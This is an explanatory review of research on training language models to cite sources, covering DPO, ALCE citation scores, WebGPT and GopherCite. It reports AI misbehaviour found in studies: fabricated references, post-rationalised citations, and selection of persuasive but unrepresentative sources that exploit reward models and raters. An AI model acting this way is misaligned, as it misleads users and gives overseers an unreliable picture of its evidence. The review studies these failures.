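# Fine-tuning language models to cite as people prefer

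## How a language model comes to cite, and how citations are scored

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chatbots and AI search services run on language models, and most now add citations to their answers. These are markers, links or quotations that tie a statement to a source so that readers can check it. Developers shape how a model cites by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller and more selective set of examples. The examples often record what people did when they answered questions with sources, or which of two answers people preferred. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) are early systems trained this way. More recently, researchers have also run experiments to find out which statements people want a source for.

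### The decisions in a cited answer

Citing sources in an answer involves four separate questions that are easily confused: whether a statement needs a source, which source to cite, where to place the marker, and whether the source supports the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an answer that gets the first of these wrong. A user asks how long the character Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*, and the model replies that in the novel *The Choice* she is in a coma for three months. It attaches two documents to the word "novel" and three to the title, which was already in the question, but none to "three months", which is what the user wanted to know.

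Cite-worthiness is how much a statement calls for a source, regardless of which source is cited. Most research has focused on choosing the source. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) treat cite-worthiness as a separate question. They point out that users cannot verify what they read if there are too few citations, but become less satisfied and make less accurate decisions if there are too many.

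Whether a language model cites depends on which token it produces next. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied this choice in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Once the model has written that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, it can open a bracket for a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which ones changed the choice. No single component controlled it. Corrupting one important component could remove more than 60% of the citing behaviour, yet restoring one alone typically brought back only 10–30%. Multiplying the output of the contributing components by 1.2 produced more than 90% of the missing citations.

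### Citing a retrieved page and citing from memory

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software retrieves passages for the user's question, numbers them, and adds them to the model's prompt. The model then cites passages by number. If a cited number matches a passage in the prompt, the source exists, though it may be the wrong one.

Without retrieval, a model must write references from what its parameters retain of the training text. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call these internal citations, and call retrieved ones external. Internal citations can look right even when they are wrong. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain that references follow a rigid template, which a model can fill with surnames, venues and title words that often occur together in a field, whether or not such a paper exists. They asked 13 models for references in 40 areas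 of computer science and looked up the titles in bibliographic databases and on the web. The share of invented references ranged from 14% for the best model to 95% for the worst. Their matching rule rejects only about 0.4% of real references, so faulty lookups explain very little of these rates.

Newer models still fabricate references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4% for models without web search. Among the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabrications and 31.8% were correct in every bibliographic field.

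Web search helps a great deal, but a model that can search may still cite sources from memory. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked links given by ten models and research agents from 2025 or earlier. They counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had never saved a copy. By this definition, between 3% and 13% of links were invented. For four OpenAI models, every dead link was missing from the archive, which suggests that the models composed those addresses instead of copying them from search results, although the researchers could not inspect the systems to confirm this. In a separate experiment, three models that could call a link-checking tool reduced their share of dead links to below 1%.

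Training can also improve citation from memory. Huang, Chen and colleagues continued the pretraining of two small Qwen models on documents with their titles attached. They added synthetic questions and answers that led from title to fact and from fact to title. Citation precision, the share of citations that help to support their statement, was up to 30.2 percentage points higher than with attached titles alone. When the model answers, the software restricts its citations to titles that exist in the collection. This prevents invented sources, but the model can still cite the wrong one.

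### From pretraining to human preferences

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous amount of text, and this training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of each token that actually comes next. The text includes encyclopedia articles and papers with reference lists, so the model learns what citations look like, but it may still not supply them when asked. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* that the pretrained LLaMA-2-7B cited sources for only a very small portion of its sentences, even with worked examples in the prompt.

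Their first remedy was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training of a model to reproduce example answers. ChatGPT wrote these examples, though people write them in other experiments. One limitation of SFT is that it shows the model good answers but not how bad the alternatives are. Good examples are also hard to write. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not easily have written either, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give this as a reason why later work turned to comparisons.

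The unit of such data is the preference pair: two outputs for the same prompt, one marked as better. A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give any answer a score that predicts human choice. Writing $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

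$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the answering model unchanged but takes n times as much compute per answer. Rejection sampling instead uses the highest-scoring answers as new examples for SFT. Both methods favour answers that the scorer overrates as well as answers that are good. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, kept the best of four ChatGPT answers according to an automatic citation score. On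 one set of questions, that score rose by 8.6 points, while the equivalent score from human raters rose by 4.6.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model itself. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Reward models are accurate only for the sort of text they were trained on, however, so the standard objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

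$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the SFT model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much their probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. A larger $\beta$ penalizes this difference more heavily.

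### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has a known best solution: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solved for the reward, this gives

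$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi$ is that best solution. The awkward rescaling term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. It therefore cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, and the rest goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. The result is the DPO loss, which training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

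$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those pairs. In each pair, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose, and $y_l$ is the other answer. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's probability for it. $\Delta(y)$ is therefore the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference model. $\beta$ and $\sigma$ are as before, and log is the natural logarithm.

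Take a prompt that asks for the capital of Germany and supplies two documents. Document 1 states that the capital is Berlin; document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife. Both answers in the pair say "Berlin", but one cites document 1 and the other document 2, and the annotator picks the answer that cites document 1. Suppose the log-probabilities are these:

| Answer | Reference model | After training | Change |
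|---|---|---|---|
| Cites document 1 (chosen) | −6 | −2 | +4 |
| Cites document 2 (rejected) | −5 | −11 | −6 |

Before training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both changes are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = ln 2 = 0.693. After training, the change for the chosen answer exceeds the change for the rejected one by 10. With β = 0.1, the value Ando and Harada used, the loss is −log σ(0.1 × 10) = −log σ(1) = 0.313.

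At a margin of 10, the odds of citing document 1 over document 2 have grown by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, but the formula gives only a 73% chance that a person would choose document 1. A small β therefore lets the model change a lot before the loss flattens out. As the model gets a pair right, the pair's weight in the update falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 at a margin of 10.

The loss also depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it can fall while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. This pair is unusual because the answers differ only in the marker. When answers also differ in length, tone and content, the annotator's choice trains the model on all of these at once, and only part of the signal is about citations.

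### Citation recall, precision and F1

The most common scores for measuring whether training has improved citations come from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues published in 2023. ALCE splits an answer into statements, normally one per sentence. A natural language inference model, trained to judge whether one text entails another, then checks each statement against the sources it cites.

Citation recall is the share of statements in an answer that have at least one citation and are fully supported, or entailed, by their cited passages joined together. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support the statement they are attached to. Under ALCE, a citation is superfluous and scores zero if its passage does not support the statement on its own and the other cited passages still support the statement without it. Every citation on an unsupported statement also scores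 zero. A second passage that fully supports the statement by itself is not superfluous, since people often cite more than one source for an important claim.

Here is an answer with four statements and five citations:

- "Berlin is the capital of Germany" cites passage A, which says so.
- "The German parliament voted in 1991 to move to Berlin and moved in 1999" cites passage B for the vote and passage C for the move. Neither is enough alone, and both are necessary, so both count.
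- "The city has more than three million inhabitants" cites passage D, which gives the population, and passage E, which describes the nightlife. Passage E is superfluous.
- "It lies on the river Spree" has no citation.

Three of the four statements have full support, so recall is 75%. Four of the five citations are useful, so precision is 80%. Later work often combines the two into F1, their harmonic mean, as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) does:

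$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.75}{0.80 + 0.75} = 0.77$$

The superfluity test has a known flaw in how it handles partial support. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a sentence that makes more than one claim, where one passage supports the whole sentence and another supports only one of the claims. ALCE counts the second passage as redundant, although a reader might well find it useful. ALCE also scores whole sentences, so it gives no credit for placing a citation marker directly after the words it supports. *ALiiCE* therefore splits sentences into single claims.

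### What the scores leave out

A false answer can get a perfect score. If the population in passage D were wrong, recall and precision would not change, because the entailment check tests whether the passage supports the statement, not whether the passage is true.

The scores also don't establish that the model used the source. A model that learned Germany's capital in pretraining can write "Berlin" from memory and then cite any passage that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They define a citation as faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally influenced it. A supported citation can look the same whether or not it is faithful, so they tested for faithfulness by altering the prompt. They took a short phrase from an answer by Command R+, a model built for cited answers, pasted it into a passage that the answer had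 not cited for it, and ran the question again. When the new answer repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, and 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model and added a control run without the pasted words. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. When they added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still in the prompt. This happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cited statements on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Three models that other teams had trained from the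 same base, by reinforcement learning on correct answers, did no better. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so a big improvement is unlikely.

These tests are indirect. The pasted words do make a passage look more relevant, and Wallat and colleagues concede that their test assumes the insertion doesn't change how the model reaches its answer. But evidence from inside a model supports their results. In one small model answering single-fact questions, Van Dort and Heuss found that citing depended heavily on whether the same name occurred in both the document and the question, and that the model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences.

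*CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach and proposes scoring citations by whether they match those a human author would include for the same text. Its main test has 130 excerpts from computer science papers, each with one reference removed, and accuracy is the share of excerpts for which the system names the missing paper. The search agent reached 68.1%, against 69.2% for people. People who did not write the paper therefore missed the author's choice about three times in ten. Often several papers would be suitable, so this measure can count a good citation as wrong. Choi and colleagues therefore also had annotators judge the alternatives and counted any approved paper as a match, which raised the accuracy of one version of the agent from 59.7% to 71.6%.

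Matching an author's reference still presupposes that somebody has decided the sentence needs one. ALCE similarly assumes that every sentence needs a citation, because Gao and colleagues observed that almost every sentence in a model's answer does. The example answer lost 25 points of recall because its sentence about the Spree had no citation, though many readers would not want a source for it. A model trained to raise recall will learn to cite such sentences, whatever its users prefer. Models' own judgements also match those preferences poorly. When Ando and Harada asked which of two sentences needed a citation more, the best model agreed with people less than two thirds of the time.

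## WebGPT, trained on human browsing and on comparisons of cited answers

In December 2021, OpenAI published a version of its language model GPT-3 that could search the web, collect quotations and write an answer from them. GPT-3 could not operate a browser, so in *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues first trained it on recordings of people doing the same task. They then improved it using people's choices between pairs of cited answers.

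### Browsing, quoting and answering

WebGPT uses a text-only browser. At each step, the model receives a summary of the question, the quotes so far, the past actions, part of the current page and the number of actions left. It replies with one command, such as a Bing search, a click on a link or a scroll. The software carries out the command and writes a new summary, which is the model's only memory of earlier steps. In one example, the question is how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. The past actions are a search, a click on a page called "Gifts From Crows", a quotation from that page and a step back to the search results, which leaves 96 of 100 actions.

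WebGPT collects references with a command called "Quote". The model writes out a passage, or just its opening and closing words, and the software looks for that text on the current page. The software saves the passage as a reference, along with the page's title and domain name, only if it finds the text there, so WebGPT cannot invent a reference.

Browsing stops when the model issues the command to answer, runs out of actions or reaches a limit on the total length of its quotes. If the model has collected at least one quote, it receives a new prompt with the question and the numbered quotes, and writes an answer that cites them by number in brackets. The software doesn't check whether a quote supports the sentence that cites it.

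For a randomly chosen test question about why people decided that certain words were "bad", the model collected five quotes, three of them from one Vermont Public Radio page. Three of the six sentences in its answer carry a citation marker, and all three markers point to that page. One unmarked sentence, which says that bad words fall into some general categories, closely follows the wording of the third quote, but the model cites that quote only in the next sentence. ALCE would count the unmarked sentence as uncited, though few readers would have trouble finding its source.

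### What the raters did

OpenAI collected 6,209 demonstrations, in which people answered questions with the browser while the software recorded their commands. The researchers used these for SFT, which they call behaviour cloning. They also collected 21,548 comparisons, in which a person read two cited answers to the same question and chose the better one. They trained the reward model on about 16,000 of these and kept the rest for evaluation. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a dataset built from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

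Each demonstration took about 15 minutes and each comparison about 10, for a total of roughly 1,550 hours of demonstrating and 3,600 hours of comparing. Fifty-six contractors did the work, most of them with a university degree, and five of them produced about half of the data. The human preferences in WebGPT are therefore largely those of a few people following detailed instructions.

Contractors were instructed to rate how trustworthy each source was, mark how well the references supported each claim, and then give an overall rating that took everything into account. They had to judge whether a reliable reference supported a claim or it was common knowledge, but did not have to find out whether it was true.

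Nakano and colleagues required references mainly to make answers easier for raters to judge. Judging whether a technical claim is true may take expertise or a long search, and two raters may search differently and reach opposite verdicts. Checking whether a quoted passage supports the claim is a smaller task with clearer rules. Feedback should then be more accurate, raters should agree more often, and the reward model should need fewer comparisons. The argument is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly. Their raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, and the paper gives no equivalent figure for raters who worked without references.

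An unreliable source can also support a false answer. The researchers tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. This was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, WebGPT answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The researchers give this as an example of an answer based on an unreliable source.

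The "common knowledge" rule also left raters to decide for themselves which statements could go without a source. In its post about the project, OpenAI listed this among the difficult judgement calls and doubted that the model had picked up much of the nuance.

The overall rating, reduced to better, worse or equal, was the only one of the raters' judgements used in training. For most of the project, raters had to complete the detailed steps in only a tenth of comparisons. The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other judgements, but its accuracy did not improve significantly. Raters were told to give unsupported information the highest priority when comparing two answers. Citation errors ranked fourth, together with coherence.

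### Choosing among 64 answers

The researchers used the reward model for best-of-64 sampling and for reinforcement learning, and asked people to compare the answers from each method with the SFT model's. For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, people preferred the best-of-64 answers 68% of the time, but the reinforcement learning answers only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods was hardly better than using best-of-64 alone.

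Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 68% preference rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.75, and a 58% rate to a gap of 0.32. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the SFT model's score by about 0.13. If that trend continued, matching best-of-64 with more demonstrations alone would take almost six doublings, or more than 50 times the data.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-64 selection did so well. With 64 attempts, the model visits many more websites, and the reward model can score what it found with hindsight. The reward model was also trained mostly on the SFT model's answers, with and without best-of-n selection, which may have made its mistakes easier for reinforcement learning to exploit. The 58% for reinforcement learning also depends on the baseline, because careful tuning of the SFT model had already closed much of the gap that the researchers first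 saw between the two.

People preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues take this as evidence that the comparisons were essential, since they would not expect a model that only imitates the demonstrators to outperform them. They concede that such a model might still outperform those demonstrators by being less erratic.

People preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Because Reddit answers rarely have citations, the researchers removed all citations and references from WebGPT's answers to make it harder to tell the two apart. They also hired new raters, gave them minimal instructions, and asked them to use a search engine to check any claims that weren't obvious. The 69% therefore reflects preferences about the text of the answers, although the reward model that selected WebGPT's answers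 had the references as input. The researchers consider the 56% more meaningful, partly because raters could check those answers against their references.

None of these figures measures citation quality. The study has no equivalent of citation recall or precision, and it doesn't include a version of WebGPT trained on the same comparisons with the references removed. An answer could win because it had better sources, was clearer or was more complete. The writing seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of sources, since it explained slightly more of the variation in reward than browsing did, despite taking far fewer steps. An answer could even win by having more citations, since *Search Arena* (2026) found that their number influences which answers users prefer. In DeepMind's GopherCite, published the year after WebGPT, raters judged separately whether the sources supported an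 answer.

### Convincing references and fair ones

Nakano and colleagues raise a more serious objection, that their method rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, whether or not the references fairly represent the evidence.

Suppose six good studies have tested a sleep remedy, and only one found that it works. An answer that quotes this study and recommends the remedy has a reliable source and a passage that supports its claim. The rater sees only what the model quoted, so the other five studies don't lower the answer's rating. A more cautious answer that quotes all six may look less useful. Best-of-64 makes this worse, because 64 attempts are more likely than one to include an answer that is both one-sided and persuasive.

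The researchers expect the problem to grow with more capable models and more difficult or subjective questions. OpenAI concludes in its post that citing sources will eventually not be enough for people to evaluate accuracy. Citations also make an answer look authoritative, so users may rely on it even when it contains basic errors.

Early evidence suggested that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question. In a small experiment, the researchers took ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. For the moon landing, the neutral question was when it happened, and the affirming one was why the government faked it. Affirming questions tended to produce inaccurate answers more often, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. The models also refuted the false beliefs more often than they affirmed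 them, and the researchers found no clear evidence that the wording changed this.

This is weak evidence of cherry-picking. Nobody checked whether the quotes were unrepresentative of what the model had read, and a search for why the government faked the moon landing will tend to find pages that say it did anyway. The experiment also left out the SFT model, so we can't tell from it whether training on preferences made things worse.

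Another test in the same paper suggests that some of the slant was there before the reward model played any part. The researchers asked the SFT model, without the reward model, what a wedding looks like 64 times. Twenty answers mentioned America or Americans, and only four focused on another named culture. Possible causes include the pretraining text, the search results and the contractors' viewpoints.

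To address this, Nakano and colleagues propose debate, in which models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim. In the example of the sleeping remedy, an opposing model would show the rater the five studies that the first answer left out. Nakano and colleagues did not try debate with WebGPT. It would also give raters more to read, and a comparison already took them ten minutes.

### What companies disclose about current products

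Training models to search has since become a large field. *From Search to Decision* (Zhang, 2026) reviews work on when to search, where to look and how to use the evidence, and finds gains in areas such as refining queries and choosing where to search. Companies have published much less about how their products learn to cite.

OpenAI's 30-page WebGPT paper gives the number of comparisons and the order of the raters' criteria. By contrast, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024, updated February 2025) has one sentence on training. OpenAI made the search model by further training a version of GPT-4o on synthetic data, including outputs from its reasoning model o1-preview. The announcement describes the links that users see but does not explain how the model learned to provide them.

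OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives more detail about an agent that browses many pages and writes a cited report. OpenAI trained the agent by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, and another model graded its responses. Some tasks had a known correct answer, while others came with a rubric, a list of grading criteria. The card does not specify whether any rubric covered citations. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5's answers with web search were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error, but this figure does not measure citation quality.

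Google addresses links more directly. Its *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) states that the company is training the models behind AI Mode, its conversational search, to determine "when and how to link". But its example is a link for a user who may want to finish a task on a website, such as booking tickets, which has little to do with whether a statement needs a source. The same document describes reinforcement learning that rewards statements that are likely to be accurate and are supported by the model's inputs. This is closer to citation recall, although a supported statement can still lack a link. Google does not disclose the training data, who or what judges the statements, or how much the training helped. *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025), an edition from two months later, repeats these statements without adding those details.

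Anthropic sells citation as a feature for developers. According to Anthropic (2025), the software splits a developer's documents into sentences, and Claude's answer points to the passages behind its claims. Developers don't pay for the quoted text as model output. As with WebGPT's Quote command, the quotation comes from the document and not from the model's memory. In Anthropic's internal tests, the feature improved "recall accuracy" by up to 15% over most set-ups that developers had built themselves. Those tests compared ways of getting citations, so they don't show what training contributed. The announcement doesn't describe any training for citation, but in Slashdot's *Anthropic Builds RAG Directly Into Claude Models With New Citations API*, a digest of an Ars Technica report, Anthropic's Alex Albert says that Claude had been trained to cite sources for some time, without describing the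 method. In its current documentation, Anthropic lists the feature as available on all active models.

*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an adapter for IBM's open Granite models. IBM fine-tuned this small set of extra weights to add citations to a finished answer. The adapter works on answers from any language model, so its citations do not show which passages that model used.

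*Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025), the most detailed of these accounts, describes a design for a complete AI search system. GPT-4o writes the example answers, and an entailment model checks their citations. If a citation fails, the software tries other combinations of the supplied documents until one supports the claim, then removes any unnecessary documents. The answering model trains on the corrected answers by SFT, then by DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer has the corrected citations and the rejected one has the faulty citations. Unlike WebGPT's comparisons, these pairs are specifically about citations, but no person has chosen between them. The chapter does not link the method to a particular live product.

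A separate stage of the design uses reinforcement learning from user behaviour on the site, with a reward based on likes minus dislikes, divided by page views plus clicks. This avoids the cost of hiring raters for thousands of hours, but a user can like an answer without opening any of its sources.

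## GopherCite, trained on answers that raters judged supported

WebGPT's raters chose between whole answers, so OpenAI's results do not separate better sourcing from better writing. In March 2022, three months after WebGPT, DeepMind published GopherCite, a question-answering system built on its 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether each answer's source supported it, and reported results separately for SFT and preference training. The experiment is an early measurement of how much each kind of training improves the support for a model's claims, although Gopher itself is now obsolete.

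### A claim, a title and a quotation

Every GopherCite answer consists of a claim, the title of a web page and a quotation from that page. In an example about the cartoon series *Scooby-Doo*, the claim is "A Great Dane dog", the title comes from the Wikipedia article, and the quotation is a sentence that mentions "their talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo". The model writes all three parts as one string, with special markers between them.

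GopherCite's software sends the user's question unchanged to Google Search and puts text from the results into the prompt, whereas WebGPT browses. When GopherCite samples several answers, each draws on a single page, with the software taking the pages in turn. Best-of-64 therefore selects a page as well as a wording.

To keep the quotations accurate, the software restricts which tokens the model can write, a method called constrained decoding. The model can write anything in the claim, but in the title it has to copy the title of a page in the prompt. In the quotation, it can only continue the passage, start another excerpt from the pages or close the quotation. After "their talking Great", for example, it can write "Dane" but not a word that the pages do not contain. Without this restriction, the SFT model still copied perfectly about 75% of the time. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured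 Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that newer models asked for verbatim evidence still often change a few tokens.

GopherCite writes its claim before the quotation, so the quotation may be a post-rationalisation, and Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not rule this out. In the podcast interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Filan objected that the training seems to reward inventing a convincing justification. Irving, one of the paper's authors, answered that a single quotation was never meant to be enough, and that tracing where an answer came from is a task for research into models' internals.

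In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often six small open models that cite retrieved passages answer from memory instead. They replaced a value, such as a date, throughout the passages and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original value, it had answered from memory. Depending on the model, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test, and more often when the false date was further from the true one. The four larger models still cited a source for 89% to 100% of the claims they answered from memory. With GopherCite's format, a reader would at least see the contradiction, because the quotation has to match the page.

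### What the raters judged

Raters saw a question and two answers, each with its quotation, and judged whether each answer was plausible and whether it was supported. An answer was plausible if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation. It was supported if the quotation alone was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. An answer that the rater knew to be false was not supported.

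An answer can be plausible or supported without being both. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that strawberries are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside, and quoted a page containing the same claim. Raters marked this answer as supported but not plausible, since it explains nothing. When asked for the date in a poem about a rugby match, the model gave a specific day in 1977, which was plausible but not supported because the lines it quoted from the poem contain no date.

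After these judgements, raters chose the better answer. If only one of the two was both plausible and supported, they had to choose it. Otherwise they could consider helpfulness, fluency and how much they had to read. Support therefore strongly and explicitly influences the preference pairs.

Each answer has one claim and one quotation, so a supported answer would score 100% on both citation recall and citation precision, and an unsupported answer would score zero on both. The share of supported answers therefore corresponds to both measures. But raters never had to decide whether a claim needed a quotation, because every answer came with one.

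The researchers compared candidate raters' judgments with their own and kept people who agreed with them at least 85% of the time. In the first round, 24 of 100 candidates passed, and the final pool had 113 people. They supplied all the ratings used for training and judged the test answers on Natural Questions, one of the two question sets. New raters judged the answers on the other set, ELI5. Screening makes the data more consistent, but it also means that the Natural Questions results reflect the researchers' own idea of good evidence.

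### From prompted samples to a reward model

OpenAI had paid people to write WebGPT's example answers. DeepMind avoided most of that cost by having Gopher write its own. The researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt, generated tens of thousands of candidate answers, and kept those that raters judged both plausible and supported. They used about 5,000 of these for supervised fine-tuning, which they stopped after only 60 steps to keep the model's answers varied, because best-of-n depends on that variety.

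Next, the researchers trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on 33,242 preference pairs. Raters had compared 27,425 of these, and the researchers built the other 5,817 from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset of claims adapted from Wikipedia sentences. For example, they turned the claim that Roman Atwood is a content creator into an answer to "Who is Roman Atwood?" and paired it with its negation. In other pairs, both answers made the same claim, but one came with the right quotation and the other with random sentences. These pairs teach the reward model about evidence alone, because nothing else differs. The researchers checked 50 of the automatic pairs and agreed with about 87% of the labels.

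GopherCite's reward model was trained to predict both which answer raters preferred and whether an answer was supported and plausible. WebGPT's reward model was trained only on the overall comparison. GopherCite's raters and reward model were given the question, the claim and the quotation but not the rest of the page, so neither could detect a quotation taken out of context.

In the last stage, the researchers used the reward model for best-of-n selection, reinforcement learning, or both. Reinforcement learning started from the SFT model and ran for 520 steps, with penalties for drifting from that model and for malformed answers. The researchers went through the cycle of rating and retraining four times on short-answer questions, then twice more to extend the system to longer explanations.

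### What each stage added

The researchers tested GopherCite on 115 questions from Natural Questions, a set of queries people typed into Google, and 121 from ELI5. They kept only ELI5 questions whose top Reddit answer included a link, so these questions are probably easier than usual to answer from a source. The table gives the percentage of answers raters judged both supported and plausible, with 90% confidence intervals.

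| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted Gopher, constrained quotations | – | 20.7 ± 6.1 |
| SFT, first answer | 50.4 ± 7.7 | 36.4 ± 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9 ± 7.5 | 46.3 ± 7.5 |
| SFT, best-of-64 | 80.0 ± 6.1 | 57.9 ± 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, best-of-64 | 74.8 ± 6.7 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, best-of-16 | – | 66.9 ± 7.0 |
| Human answer with human-chosen evidence | 83.5 ± 5.7 | – |

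Best-of-64 made the largest difference, raising the SFT model's score by about 30 points on Natural Questions and 21 on ELI5, far more than chance could explain. SFT also clearly outscored prompting on ELI5, by about 16 points.

Reinforcement learning improved the first answer by about 10 points on each set. If the two samples are treated as independent, the 90% interval for either gain just includes zero. Pooling the 236 questions gives a gain of 10 points with an interval of roughly 3 to 18, so reinforcement learning probably helped, though by an uncertain amount.

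These tests are too small to show whether reinforcement learning helps or hurts once best-of-n is in use. The SFT model was ahead by six answers out of 115 on Natural Questions and behind by 11 out of 121 on ELI5. Chance could explain either gap, and the ELI5 comparison also uses 64 samples for one model and 16 for the other. The researchers picked these sample sizes because they had scored best, apparently on the same questions, which tends to inflate the top scores. Raters judged the best ELI5 system on the same 121 questions again a few months later, for *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), and it scored 59% instead of 67%. Chance could explain that difference too, but the original 67% may have been a little too high.

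Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have done worse on Natural Questions with 64 samples because it used four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions, and because it made the model's answers less varied, which leaves best-of-n with less to choose from. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) describes later research with a similar pattern, in which training improved a model's single attempts but reduced how much it gained from making many.

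More samples do not always help, because best-of-n also tends to select answers that the reward model scores too highly. On ELI5, the share of plausible answers from the reinforcement learning model fell as n grew.

Other baselines show how much the choice of quotation matters. The researchers paired the correct short answers from Natural Questions with different evidence. With a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, 3.5% were supported and plausible. This rose to 19.1% with the article's first sentence, 51.3% with the sentence whose words best matched the question and answer, and 83.5% with the paragraph that a human annotator had chosen. The answers were the same, so the whole difference comes from the evidence. The SFT model's first answers, at 50.4%, did about as well as correct answers with a quotation chosen by word matching.

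Glaese and colleagues made a similar comparison with Sparrow, DeepMind's next system, which is conversational and can decide whether to show evidence. When Sparrow showed evidence, raters judged 57% of the SFT model's replies supported and plausible without best-of-n selection, and 76% with best-of-8. Adding reinforcement learning to best-of-8 gave 78%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model that was prompted but not fine-tuned reached 71% with best-of-8. In both systems, much of the improvement came from using a reward model to choose among answers.

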